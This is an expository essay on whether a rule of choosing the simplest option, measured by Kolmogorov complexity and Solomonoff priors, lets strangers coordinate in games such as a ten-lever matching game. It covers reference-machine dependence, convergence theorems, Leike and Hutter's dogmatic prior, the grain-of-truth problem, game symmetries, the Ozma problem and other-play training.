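Each lever's number can be written as a string of four bits. The added hypothesis can then be a source that produces the ten strings with any probabilities we choose. The mixture is a universal prior that comes within 0.001 of every chosen probability, and giving the original prior a smaller share brings it closer. To match positive probabilities exactly for all 16 four-bit strings, we can use the chosen probabilities for the first four bits and start a fresh universal prior after them. The result is still universal because there are only 16 possible beginnings, and each reduces a hypothesis's weight by at most a constant factor.

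Sterkenburg's 2018 book gives a similar example, with two universal priors that each put a weight of 0.9 on a different infinite sequence. Suppose the menu consists of those two sequences and each player uses a different prior. If both pick the sequence they consider more probable, they never match. If both draw at random from their priors, restricted to the menu, they match at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed fair coins.

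Ebtekar and colleagues also argue, more broadly, that any prior can pass for a preference for simplicity. If a prior gives an option probability p, there is a self-delimiting code that describes the option in log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. Suppose a player likes lever 7 and gives it a probability of 1/2, with 1/18 for each of the others. The matching code describes lever 7 in 1 bit and every other lever in 5. Lever 7 is then the simplest by 4 bits under that code, so the player's liking for it can pass for a judgement about simplicity. They conclude that "simplicity" looks like a catch-all term for any preference.

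Until something restricts the choice of machine, "choose the simplest" is compatible with pulling any lever. The rule therefore doesn't narrow down what a partner might do, which was its purpose in the proposal.

### The reply that such machines are contrived

Rathmanner and Hutter don't think these constructions threaten the idea of a universal measure of simplicity. They call the problem a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in contrived, pathological examples. A machine on which a long, complex string has a one-bit program would have to be absurdly biased towards that string, and its designer would have to know the string beforehand. They compare designing such a machine to building a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into the hardware.

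They also explain how one might detect a programming language designed to make a particular string look simple. Someone could invent a language in which a variable j already holds a long string, so that "print j" is a complete program for it. But when that program is compiled into assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor runs, the code has to contain the whole string, which reveals the complexity that the new language appeared to remove.

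They therefore offer one possible criterion: a machine is natural if some agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 bits. To imitate the biased machine V, the reference machine needs a routine that checks the first bit and then either prints x or runs the rest of the program. Say this takes 30 bits, not counting x.

| What the biased machine puts first | Bits to specify x | Length of interpreter | Passes the test? |
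|---|---|---|---|
| A string of a million random bits | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,030 | no |
| One lever out of ten | 4 | 34 | yes |

The reply is convincing for the million random bits. Nobody would build such a machine by accident, and any sensible limit would exclude it. But biasing a machine towards a lever takes only the few bits needed to specify which lever, so the biased machine is almost as simple as the neutral one, and its designer doesn't need to know anything special.

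A stricter limit wouldn't solve the problem. Ten machines can each put a different lever first. If each machine's interpreter encodes its lever's number in four bits, all ten interpreters have the same length, so any limit admits all of them or none. Some of the numbers might have shorter descriptions than others on the reference machine, but using those descriptions to compare the interpreters would only reproduce the reference machine's own ranking of the levers, and the players would need to have agreed on that machine already. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that there is no such agreement, and that choosing the "most natural" machine as the standard of naturalness is circular.

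They argue that the exact choice of machine isn't critical, because description lengths on natural machines will be approximately equal. That may well be good enough for predicting a long sequence. But in a game with ten levers, a one-bit difference can decide which lever is simplest, so two players using different machines can get approximately matching lengths for each lever and still choose different levers.

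The proposal also needs some bias. On a machine that treated all ten levers evenly, they would tie, and neither player would learn anything from the ranking. So its defenders can't object to a machine just because it makes one lever simpler than the rest, but they can object to where that bias comes from. Putting lever 1 first because counting starts at 1 seems more respectable than putting lever 7 first because somebody added a command for it. This objection has some merit, and people do choose 1 more often when they are trying to match. But when both kinds of bias amount to a few bits, the length of an interpreter is a poor guide to which kind a machine has.

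### Short translators and large effects

Leike and Hutter give a more striking example of how much a bias can do even when it takes little code to specify. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter that chooses whatever action has the highest expected reward under a universal prior over possible environments. For any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program can carry out, they construct an environment that works normally until the agent first departs from the policy and gives no reward after that. They then give this environment most of the weight in a new universal prior, called the dogmatic prior.

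An agent with this prior follows the policy as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold ε. It never learns that the punishment is imaginary, because it never deviates from the policy. The policy can be very bad. In one corollary, Leike and Hutter choose the prior so that "do nothing" scores within ε of the maximum on a measure of intelligence weighted by that same prior.

They also work out how long the translators are. The machine behind the dogmatic prior can run the original machine's programs if each is lengthened by log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 10 bits when ε is one thousandth. The translator in the other direction has a fixed overhead and must also describe the original machine, the policy and ε. A policy as simple as "do nothing" adds few bits. The translators therefore need not be long, even when the bias controls everything the agent does.

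A second construction, the indifference prior, resembles the machine on which all ten levers tie. It applies to an agent that maximizes reward over only its first m steps. It uses a new machine whose programs each begin with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all the scramblings, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal. The old machine's programs need only m extra bits to run on the new one, or 10 bits for a lifetime of ten steps.

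Leike and Hutter say that both machines should count as unnatural, and they consider requiring short translators in both directions. But they point out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine, and they call Markus Müller's earlier attempt to find natural machines without a reference machine remarkable but unsuccessful. Their results show that a difference of a few bits between machines can completely change what a reasoner does if it has to act before evidence can correct its prior. These results concern an agent that acts alone in an unknown environment, so they don't show that two players in a coordination game would fail to match.

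### Which comes first, the machines or the menu?

Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter explains that the invariance theorem can be reassuring or nearly useless, depending on whether one chooses the machines or the string first.

Suppose we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings. Translating a program from one machine to the other adds 100 bits in one direction and 120 in the other, so the two description lengths of a string never differ by more than 120 bits. That is at most 0.12 bits per bit of string for a string of 1,000 bits, and at most 0.00012 for a string of a million. The difference per bit shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, and in this sense the choice of machine stops mattering.

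If we fix the string first and choose the machines afterwards, the difference between its description lengths on the two machines can be as large as we like. For example, we can require every program for one machine to begin with another thousand 0s. That machine is still universal, but it now needs a thousand more bits to describe the string. The theorem still holds because the new pair of machines has a new constant, but nothing limits how large that constant can be.

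The two statements sound alike:

- For any two machines, there is a constant that limits their disagreement about every string.
- For any string, there is a constant that limits the disagreement between every two machines.

The first is the invariance theorem. The second is false.

Sterkenburg makes the same point about probabilities. The ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give a string can be anything if we choose the string before the priors. If we choose the priors first and the ratio never exceeds 2^120, we can spread that factor over the length of the string. The factor per bit is then about 1.09 for a string of 1,000 bits, about 1.0001 for a million bits, and 2^30, or about a billion, for the four bits needed to number a lever.

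Two actual players do have fixed machines, so some constant limits their disagreement. But they are choosing once from ten short options, so the total difference in bits matters, even if it would be negligible relative to the length of a long string. A player who knows nothing about her partner's machine has a harder problem. Her menu is fixed, but she must allow for every machine he might be using, and no single constant limits the disagreement across all of them.

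Rathmanner and Hutter accept that the choice of universal machine matters for short sequences. For any short sequence and any continuation, they write, one can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation, and the predictions become independent of the machine only as the sequence gets longer. Two strangers who pull a lever once have no shared history, so they have only a short sequence to work with.

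## Whether more data or repeated play removes the disagreement

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory usually grant that the choice of reference machine matters at first, but reply that its effect becomes negligible as evidence grows, because the constant in the invariance theorem stays fixed. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the convergence reply. Whether it helps two players depends on whether the conventions themselves, the record the players learn from, or the number of attempts is growing.

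### Longer conventions

Suppose each convention is a complete traffic code whose shortest program has about a million bits. If translating between the players' machines takes at most 120 bits, their measurements of a code's length differ by no more than about 0.012%. But two codes might be identical except that one requires driving on the left and the other on the right. On her machine the left-hand code might take 1,000,000 bits and the right-hand code 1,000,003, while on his they might take 1,000,060 and 1,000,058. She therefore picks left and he picks right. Almost all of each code's length cancels in the comparison, so the choice depends on a difference of a few bits, just as it would if the only options were "left" and "right".

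Length does help when the difference between the options grows with it. Suppose a convention has to settle, at each of 1,000 junctions, whether north–south or east–west traffic goes first. There are 2^1000 possible conventions, and most of them are arbitrary lists that take about 1,000 bits to describe. Suppose also that "north–south always goes first" takes 30 bits on her machine, and that translating a description adds 120 bits from her machine to his and 100 bits from his to hers. The rule then takes at most 150 bits on his machine. Any convention he finds simpler must take fewer than 150 bits on his machine, and so fewer than 250 on hers. Fewer than 2^250 conventions are that short, so the theorem rules out all but a minute fraction of the possible conventions.

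Unfortunately, "east–west always goes first" is almost certainly among the conventions that remain. Longer conventions let the players rule out the untidy options, which they were unlikely to choose anyway, but the tidy options still differ by only a few bits.

### Learning from the same record

A shared record is more promising. Suppose the two players are newcomers to a town where everyone already follows some convention, and both watch the same residents before they have to act. Both judge hypotheses by minimum description length. If a hypothesis gives probability p to everything they observe, encoding those observations with its help takes log₂(1/p) bits on every machine. The length of the hypothesis itself does depend on the machine, but the newcomers count it only once, however much they observe.

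Suppose hypothesis A is 40 bits shorter than hypothesis B on one person's machine and 60 bits longer on another's, so the two people disagree by 100 bits. If A gives each new observation twice the probability that B does, each observation favours A by 1 bit. The first person already prefers A, and the second will prefer it after 61 observations. If the observations favour B by the same amount instead, the first person will switch to B after 41. About 100 observations are enough for them to agree, however the 100 bits are divided between them.

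Real behaviour is noisier. Suppose residents keep left two-thirds of the time under A and one-third of the time under B. Each resident seen on the left is then 1 bit of evidence for A, and each on the right is 1 bit for B. If A is true, the average gain for A is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a bit per observation, so overcoming 100 bits takes about 300 observations, which is still not many in a busy town.

There is a general guarantee behind this arithmetic. A Solomonoff predictor is equivalent to a weighted average of many simpler predictors, whose weights depend on the reference machine. Sterkenburg measures the performance of such a predictor by its logarithmic loss. If it gave probability p to what actually happened next, it loses log₂(1/p) bits: nothing if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if it gave 1/1,024. For any predictor i in the average, with starting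 weight w(i), and for any record whatever,

total loss of the average − total loss of i ≤ log₂(1/w(i))

This follows because the average assigns every record at least w(i) times the probability that i assigns it, and taking logarithms turns the factor w(i) into a constant number of bits.

This applies to the newcomers. If the residents follow a fixed rule without exception, a predictor that knows the rule loses nothing, so a newcomer who initially gives that rule a weight of 2^(−20) can lose at most 20 bits ever. If she does whatever she thinks a resident is most likely to do in each round, she guesses wrong only when she gave the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less, and she then loses at least 1 bit. She therefore makes at most 20 mistakes. If the other newcomer chooses the same way and his machine gives the rule a weight of 2^(−120), he makes at most 120. In all but at most 140 rounds,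 both do what the residents do and therefore match each other. Leike and Hutter cite a similar bound on errors as the reason Solomonoff's method works for prediction whatever the machine.

This is a success for the convergence reply, but the bound limits only how many mistakes the newcomers make, not when they make them. Neth's example is a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, the rule "print zeros forever" has a shorter program than the rule "print ten zeros, then ones". On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second rule has the shorter program. (The name alludes to Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to emeralds observed so far if they are green and to the rest if they are blue.) Both rules fit the first ten zeros perfectly, so those observations favour neither. The two players can therefore study the whole record and still disagree about the eleventh digit.

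Another zero would refute the rule that changes after ten zeros, but a rule that changes after a thousand could take its place. He may therefore make one of his 120 permitted mistakes much later, perhaps on the only day that matters. A record also doesn't directly answer questions it never covered. Two strangers who have watched people drive on the left for years can't learn from that which of them should ring back when a phone call is cut off.

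### Drawing and searching

Without a record, the players could still rely on having many attempts. One method is to draw conventions at random from their Solomonoff priors. Switching from her machine U to his machine V lowers a convention's prior by a factor of at most 2^c(V,U), so for every convention x

P_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c(V,U)) × P_U(x)

Neth uses the same relation to prove that the priors eventually converge. Here it gives a lower limit on the chance of matching. Multiplying both sides by P_U(x) and adding up over the menu gives

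Σ P_U(x) P_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c(V,U)) × Σ P_U(x)²

The sum on the right is the chance that two players would match if both used U. If that chance is 0.25 and the translator is 10 bits long, players on different machines are guaranteed a chance of at least 0.25/1,024, or about 0.00024. Two people who each pull one of ten levers at random have a 0.1 chance of matching, which is about 400 times as high.

The actual chance may be much higher than the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the size of the menu, whereas picking uniformly at random works less well as the menu grows. With more than 4,096 equally good options, uniform choice gives a chance below 0.00024, and when the players may name any whole number, they can't pick uniformly at all. However, each player here draws from the whole prior and sometimes gets something that isn't on the menu. If they both discard such results and draw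 again, their probabilities have to be rescaled, and the guarantee must allow for translation in both directions. With 10 bits each way, the guarantee falls to about 0.00000024.

The players can also use repeated attempts to search. Suppose she chooses the same option x every time, while he tries options in order of simplicity on his machine. At most 2^n options have self-delimiting programs of n bits or fewer, so he reaches x within 2^K_V(x) attempts. Since K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + c(V,U), translating between the machines multiplies this limit by up to 2^c(V,U). The table shows the guarantees for both drawing and searching, assuming that two players on U would match a quarter of the time by drawing and that x has an 8-bit program on U.

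| Translation cost c(V,U) | Chance of matching by drawing, at least | Attempts needed by searching, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.25 | 256 |
| 5 bits | 0.0078 | 8,192 |
| 10 bits | 0.00024 | 262,144 |
| 100 bits | 2 × 10^(−31) | 3 × 10^32 |

A constant that is negligible when added to a million bits has an enormous effect when it appears in an exponent. With only ten levers, the size of the constant doesn't matter, but simplicity doesn't help either, because a player finds his partner's lever within ten attempts whatever order he tries them in.

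Searching also requires one player to wait while the other searches. If both wait, they never match unless they happened to start on the same option. If both search, they can repeatedly fail to match. For example, if they rank two options in opposite orders, one tries A then B while the other tries B then A. Deciding who waits is itself a coordination problem with two equally good solutions.

### When two predictors converge

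The convergence reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, and Neth explains how it applies. The theorem requires that the two players' priors agree about which events have probability zero. Any two Solomonoff priors do, once rescaled so that their probabilities add up properly, because each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. If both players then observe the same sequence, one digit at a time, their largest disagreement about the probability of any future event shrinks to zero "almost surely", which means on every sequence except perhaps for a set to which the players give probability zero.

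Sterkenburg proves that for every universal machine there is another, and an infinite sequence on which the two machines' predictions never converge. Finding such a sequence is hard, because the two predictors' total losses can't differ by more than a constant. The proof relies on Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik's construction of a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness but keeps some Solomonoff predictor from converging. Sterkenburg had written in 2016 that any two of these predictors must eventually agree, but in his book he calls that claim careless and corrects it.

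Simpler methods of prediction do better in this respect. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap studied a family of rules that, for two options, estimate the chance of another "left" as

(number of lefts so far + λ/2) / (number of observations + λ)

where λ says how slowly to learn. After ten lefts in a row, a player with λ = 2 gives the next left a probability of 0.92, and a player with λ = 100 gives it 0.55. After 10,000 lefts they give it 0.9999 and 0.995. The terms containing λ become negligible on every sequence, without exceptions. These rules can afford that guarantee because they look only at how often each outcome has occurred, so they would never notice that left and right alternate.

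For players in a game, exceptions with probability zero are a small worry. A bigger one is that the theorem gives no limit on how long convergence takes. Neth accepts long-run convergence for the sake of argument but points out, citing Adam Elga, that it does not remove disagreement in the short run. Most of Neth's paper is about whether real reasoners can have even the long-run guarantee.

### Players with finite computers

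Since description length is uncomputable, real players might run candidate programs for a limited time and keep the shortest one that has printed the option so far. This gives them a new way to disagree, even when both use the same machine.

Suppose the menu consists of two strings of twenty decimal digits. Option A comes from very far into the expansion of π, and option B has a modest pattern that a program can reproduce quickly. The lengths below are invented.

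| Steps allowed per program | Shortest program found for A | Shortest program found for B | Simplest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 70 bits (quotes the digits) | 60 bits | B |
| One quadrillion | 50 bits (calculates π) | 60 bits | A |

The player with the slower computer picks B, and the one with the faster computer picks A. Neither has made an error. The second player cannot be sure that A is the final answer, because a longer search might find a 45-bit program for B. The players could avoid the problem by agreeing on a time limit in advance, but then they would have to share that limit as well as a rule and a machine.

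Neth argues that even a long record need not settle this disagreement, and presents defenders of Solomonoff's theory with a dilemma. They appeal to convergence when critics object that the prior depends on the machine, and to computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute the prior. But the approximations don't inherit the convergence.

The reason goes back to an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the prior gives a probability of no more than 1/2, given the digits so far. A computer can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable. But the prior never predicts the next digit better than a coin toss would, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable prior therefore fails to predict at least one computable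 sequence, and different priors can fail on different ones.

Neth's simplest example is a prior that treats each digit as a fair coin toss, and so gives probability 0 to an infinite sequence of zeros. Suppose he uses that prior, with "left" for zero, while she gives half of her probability to "always left" and half to coin tossing. After ten lefts in a row, she thinks another left is 99.95% likely. He thinks it is 50% likely, and still does after a million lefts. Their disagreement about whether everyone will keep left forever grows towards the maximum possible, since her probability approaches 1 and his is always 0. At the start, she gave this outcome a chance of one-half, while he was certain that it wouldn't happen. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that, more generally, if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first also gives positive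 probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

Coin tossing is hard to exclude on principle as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior, although nobody would seriously choose it, because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit. Neth considers requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. That would restore convergence, but it would mean assuming in advance that some computable patterns never occur, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

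Players in a coordination game can accept that limitation more easily than a theorist of induction can, because they don't need to detect every pattern as long as they miss the same ones. Two players who both considered only a hundred simple rules, and gave each some weight, would converge well enough in a town that followed one of those rules. They would still need to have the same hundred rules, or at least lists that both included the one the town follows.

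### Players who never try the alternative

So far the players have learned by watching other people, but a player who learns only from the results of her own actions may never see the evidence that would change her mind. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, she expects permanent punishment for any departure from a fixed policy, so she can follow that policy indefinitely without testing whether the punishment is real.

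As long as the agent in Leike and Hutter's construction obeys, every observation is equally probable in the imaginary punishing world and its ordinary picture of the world, so no observation changes the balance between the two. If the threshold ε is 0.01, the agent starts about 99% sure that disobedience brings zero reward forever, and is still that sure after a million rounds of obedience. The remaining 1% makes disobedience worth at most about 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the best possible outcome. Such an agent can play a mediocre slot machine forever, even when several others are available. Its beliefs about that machine become accurate, but it learns nothing about the others.

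The game with the cat, the dog and the light, in which Alice can take a sure 5 by removing the wall, shows how this could affect coordination. If she and Bob played many times and could see each round's result, she could spend a few rounds learning how Bob reads the light and then earn 10 in every later round. But a dogmatic Alice keeps removing the wall. To her, Bob is just part of an unknown environment, and she never collects the evidence she needs to learn how he responds.

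The dogmatic prior is less likely to trap players in the ten-lever game. A player whose lever never matches gets nothing, and an agent that expects almost no reward from obeying the prior has little to lose by deviating. The risk of getting stuck is therefore greatest in games where players who fail to coordinate still get a tolerable reward.

Leike and Hutter also describe exceptions. A sufficiently patient agent that knows it can always recover from its mistakes will learn to act well, and so will a predictor that considers only the next reward. A more general remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks to zero on any universal machine. However, it must take actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it can satisfy the guarantee by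 entering a trap where no better action remains.

### Two players learning about each other

The newcomers had an easy task in one respect, because the residents weren't trying to learn from them. Suppose instead that two players are each trying to match the other, using past rounds to predict the other's next move. In the first round she pulls lever 3 and he pulls lever 7. If each assumes that the other will stay put, she moves to 7 and he moves to 3, and they keep swapping. After three rounds she notices that he alternates, so she expects him to pull 3 next and stays on 3. He reasons the same way about her and stays on 7. Both hypotheses fitted the record perfectly, but both predictions failed because the players revised their hypotheses at the same time.

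Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. They eventually do so if they see each other's moves, choose the best response to their beliefs, and give some positive probability to the strategies that the others actually follow. Kalai and Lehrer called this positive probability a "grain of truth".

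It is surprisingly hard to ensure that each player gives some probability to the other's actual strategy. If both players consider only the strategies in some class, each player's best response to those beliefs must also be in the class, or the other will have given it no probability. A few small classes have this property. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a fixed round or until another player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind. But the class of all computable strategies runs into Putnam's difficulty, because a mixture of them all isn't computable and a best response to it may not be either. Several impossibility theorems suggested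 that no rich class would work, and 22 years passed before researchers found one that did.

They did so with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the behaviour of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A program may ask whether another program's chance of printing "left" is greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below p. If the chance is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradictions. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely than not to print "left" and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints "left" half the time, so its chance is exactly p and the random answer is allowed.

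*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used such oracles to give the first formal solution. It also found that, even with a grain of truth, an agent that always chooses the best response to its beliefs may never learn to act well if the players don't know what game they are in, for much the same reason as the dogmatic agent. Agents that use Thompson sampling do converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Such an agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, so it sometimes tries actions that aren't the best response to its beliefs as a whole.

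Wyeth and colleagues extended and corrected that work. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. They prove that ordinary best-responding players converge when the game is known, which the 2016 paper had suggested without a full proof. They also prove convergence for Thompson sampling when the game is unknown. A computer can approximate the strategies as closely as one likes, but it can't determine how close it is at any given moment.

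The grain-of-truth problem therefore has a solution in principle, but that solution doesn't guarantee that players of a coordination game will coordinate. If both players pull one of ten levers at random in every round, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because no lever is a better reply than another to random play. They are also in equilibrium if both always pull the same lever, whichever lever it is. So even if the pair is certain to converge to some equilibrium, they may go on earning 0.1 points a round.

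The theorems also assume that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say that their result makes equilibrium look natural insofar as it is "natural to supply players with a common reflective oracle". In their account, the oracle selects one consistent set of mutual expectations that everybody knows. A game with ten equally good conventions has at least ten such sets, one for each lever that both players might expect each other to choose. An oracle that selected one of these sets would therefore make the choice that the players were trying to make without prior agreement.

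## Options that differ only in name

Suppose the two players have resolved the earlier difficulties by measuring description length on the same universal machine, allowing programs the same running time, and each expecting the other to pick the simplest option. If each must then choose one of ten identical levers, they still have only a one-in-ten chance of matching. They can rank options by simplicity only if the options differ in some way, and nothing in the rules or payoffs of this game distinguishes one lever from another.

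### Why symmetric options get equal treatment

Let R(a, b) be the number of points the pair earns when she pulls lever a and he pulls lever b. A relabelling φ shuffles the names, so that the lever called a is now called φ(a). It is a symmetry if, for every a and b,

R(φ(a), φ(b)) = R(a, b)

After such a relabelling, the payoff table looks exactly as it did before. (If the game has several rounds or hidden information, the relabelling must preserve those features too.)

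Now take any rule that gives each lever a probability and uses only the game's structure. New names shouldn't change which levers the rule favours, so in the renamed game it gives φ(a) the probability it used to give a. But if φ is a symmetry, the renamed game is identical to the original, so the rule must give the same advice for both. Therefore

probability of φ(a) = probability of a

For any two of ten identical levers, some symmetry of the game swaps them, so each lever gets a probability of 1/10. A rule can choose one option with certainty only if every symmetry of the game leaves that option in place.

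No program of any length, on any machine, can pick out lever 3 from the structure alone, because such a program would be a rule of the forbidden kind. The same is true of every other lever, so none of them has a description in these terms, and there are no description lengths to compare.

A symmetry has to preserve the whole game, so some apparent symmetries turn out to be false. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, give an example in which she chooses a row, he chooses a column, and each receives the amount shown:

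| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 7 |
| Middle | 10 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 10 |

The two ways of earning 10 are distinguishable because of the payoffs in the top row, even though neither player is aiming for them. Without that row, Middle and Bottom would be interchangeable as long as Left and Right were swapped too, but swapping Left and Right changes the top row.

### An odd lever, a middle lever and two square roots

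In the variant of the lever game that Hu and colleagues use to introduce their method, nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine can trade names in 9! = 362,880 ways without changing the game, but every symmetry leaves the tenth alone. A rule that uses only the structure must give the nine the same probability p, which leaves 1 − 9p for the odd one. If both players follow it, they earn on average

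9p² + 0.9(1 − 9p)²

Their expected payoff is largest when p = 0, which means both pull the 0.9 lever every time and earn 0.9. If they spread their choices evenly over the nine better levers, they would earn an average of 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever pays 0.1 less than the others, but both players can identify it.

The odd lever would be worth pulling even if it earned much less. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics work out a case with four objects, three of which pay $12 if two players choose the same one. The fourth is the better choice if it pays more than $4, because choosing at random among the other three earns an average of $4. By the same reasoning, the threshold with nine levers worth 1 point each is 1/9 of a point.

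Uniqueness doesn't quite determine the choice, because choosing at random among the nine is also an equilibrium. If he does that, she does best to pull one of the nine too. The players need a further principle for choosing between plans, which Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call a meta-norm. Here, "take the plan with the highest payoff for both of us" is enough.

For the second example, suppose that five levers with equal payoffs stand in a row. Both players know which levers are neighbours, but they have no shared idea of which end comes first. A symmetry now has to preserve neighbours as well as payoffs, and the only two relabellings that do are the one that changes nothing and the one that reverses the row. Reversal swaps the two end levers, and the second with the fourth, but leaves the middle lever in place. If both players pull the middle lever, they are certain to match.

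This fails with six levers, because reversing the row now moves every lever. The players' best option is to agree on a pair of levers that reversal swaps and each pull one of the two at random, which gives them a 1/2 chance of matching. But there are three such pairs: the two ends, the two in the middle, and the two in between. If one player chooses the ends and the other chooses the middle, they never match. Simplicity could help them choose the same pair, since "an end lever" and "a middle lever" are different descriptions and one may be shorter. But which one is shorter may depend on the machine, and the players may use different machines.

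The third menu is the two solutions of x² = −1, which mathematicians write as i and −i. Suppose the players may describe a number using only 0, 1, addition and multiplication. Replacing i with −i everywhere turns each complex number a + bi into a − bi, and it preserves every sum and product. For example,

(2 + i)(3 + i) = 5 + 5i and (2 − i)(3 − i) = 5 − 5i

Any description of one square root of −1 in terms of 1, addition and multiplication also fits the other. Asking for the root without the minus sign doesn't help, because each root is minus the other. The square roots of 4 can be told apart in these terms, since only one of them equals 1 + 1. Two mathematicians from separate civilisations could use i for opposite roots of −1 and agree on every theorem of this arithmetic.

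### First on whose list?

A computer usually stores a complex number as a pair of ordinary numbers, so the two roots become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the first pair may well have the shorter program. Likewise, a player who types the ten levers into a computer has to enter them in some order, and "first on the list" is then a very short description of exactly one lever. Both programs seem to single out one option, which the argument above rules out.

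Two players who use the same machine can still choose different levers, because each player's list puts the levers in an order that the game doesn't specify. Suppose there are three identical levers, which we call A, B and C, although neither player knows these names. One player happens to list them as A, B, C and the other as C, A, B. Both find that "first on the list" is the shortest description, so one pulls A and the other pulls C. Sharing a machine gives them the same ranking of list positions, which doesn't help them match when the same position holds different levers. With ten levers and two lists in independent random orders, "pull the first" matches one time in ten, as often as guessing.

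She could try putting her list into a standard order before choosing, but sorting requires some property that differs from lever to lever. Alphabetical order only works if the players also share the words: "cat" comes before "dog", but, as Hayler and colleagues point out, "Hund" comes before "Katze". (Renaming also stands in the way of Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural universal machine.)

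If someone gives both players the same printed list, the rule "pull the first" works. But the list is then a shared label, and the coordination comes from the person who printed it.

### Explaining left and right by radio

Sometimes the physical world provides a label that nobody had to agree on. The Ozma problem is whether we could explain which side we call left to someone on a distant planet if we could exchange messages but couldn't send an object or point to anything both of us can see. The science writer Martin Gardner discussed the problem in 1964, and it is named after an early radio search for extraterrestrial life.

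Ordinary definitions of left and right are circular. "The side to the west when you face north" is no help to someone who doesn't know which way is west. If we transmitted a picture as a series of dots, our correspondent might assemble each row in the opposite direction and see its mirror image. Experiments with gravity, magnets and electric currents don't help either, because the mirror image of any such experiment would work just as well. Exchanging left and right is a symmetry of these forces, so no instruction that relies only on them can distinguish the two.

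Most physicists assumed this was true of every force until 1957, when Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues published an experiment with radioactive cobalt. They cooled the cobalt almost to absolute zero and used a magnetic field to make its nuclei spin in the same direction. As the nuclei decayed, more electrons came out at one end of the spin axis than at the other. Seen from the end where most electrons emerge, the nuclei turn clockwise. In a mirror, they would appear to turn anticlockwise when seen from that end, which real cobalt nuclei never do.

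So we can tell our correspondent to build the apparatus, look from the end with more electrons and call that direction of turning "clockwise". Left and right follow from there. (A correspondent made of antimatter would get the opposite answer. In 1964 physicists found a small difference between matter and antimatter that takes care of that case too.)

With this label, two players who have never agreed on a meaning for "left" could both tell the left-hand lever of a pair from the right-hand one, but they would still have to choose between them. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics prove more generally that when new information breaks a symmetry, every equilibrium that treated symmetric options alike remains available, and new ones may be added. Players following the rule "choose the simplest" can use a label to compare the options, but the label also gives them more ways to disagree.

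How much a label helps depends on how it is distributed. If one object out of four has a different shape, players can settle on the odd one out even if they've never seen either shape before. If two objects have one shape and two have the other, the shapes don't help unless the players already agree on which shape comes first. An experiment couldn't help them choose between the square roots of −1 either, since exchanging i and −i in every equation of physics would leave the predictions the same.

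### Other-play and its missing tie-breaker

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built the principle of equal treatment into their 1988 theory of how players should choose among equilibria. They required the theory to be invariant, which means that if a relabelling turns one game into another, it must also turn the first game's solution into the second's. A symmetry is a relabelling that turns a game into itself.

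Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics motivate the requirement with a story about two consultants who each advise one player. Each consultant writes the game down using her own names, so "play A" would be useless advice. They prove that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium that treats symmetric strategies alike and symmetric players alike, so the consultants always have an equilibrium to recommend.

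Hu and colleagues turned the same idea into a way of training artificial agents. The usual method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. An agent trained in this way can settle on one of the 1-point levers and score perfectly, because its copy has settled on the same one. In other-play, the agent practises with a copy whose levers a random symmetry has relabelled. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and J is their average score, the agent looks for the strategies that maximise

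average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

In the game with the odd lever, this changes which strategy is best:

| Strategy | Score with an exact copy | Score with a relabelled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull one particular 1-point lever | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pull a random 1-point lever | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game, the other-play agents learned to choose the 0.9 lever and earned 0.9 with partners from separate training runs. The self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with partners from other runs.

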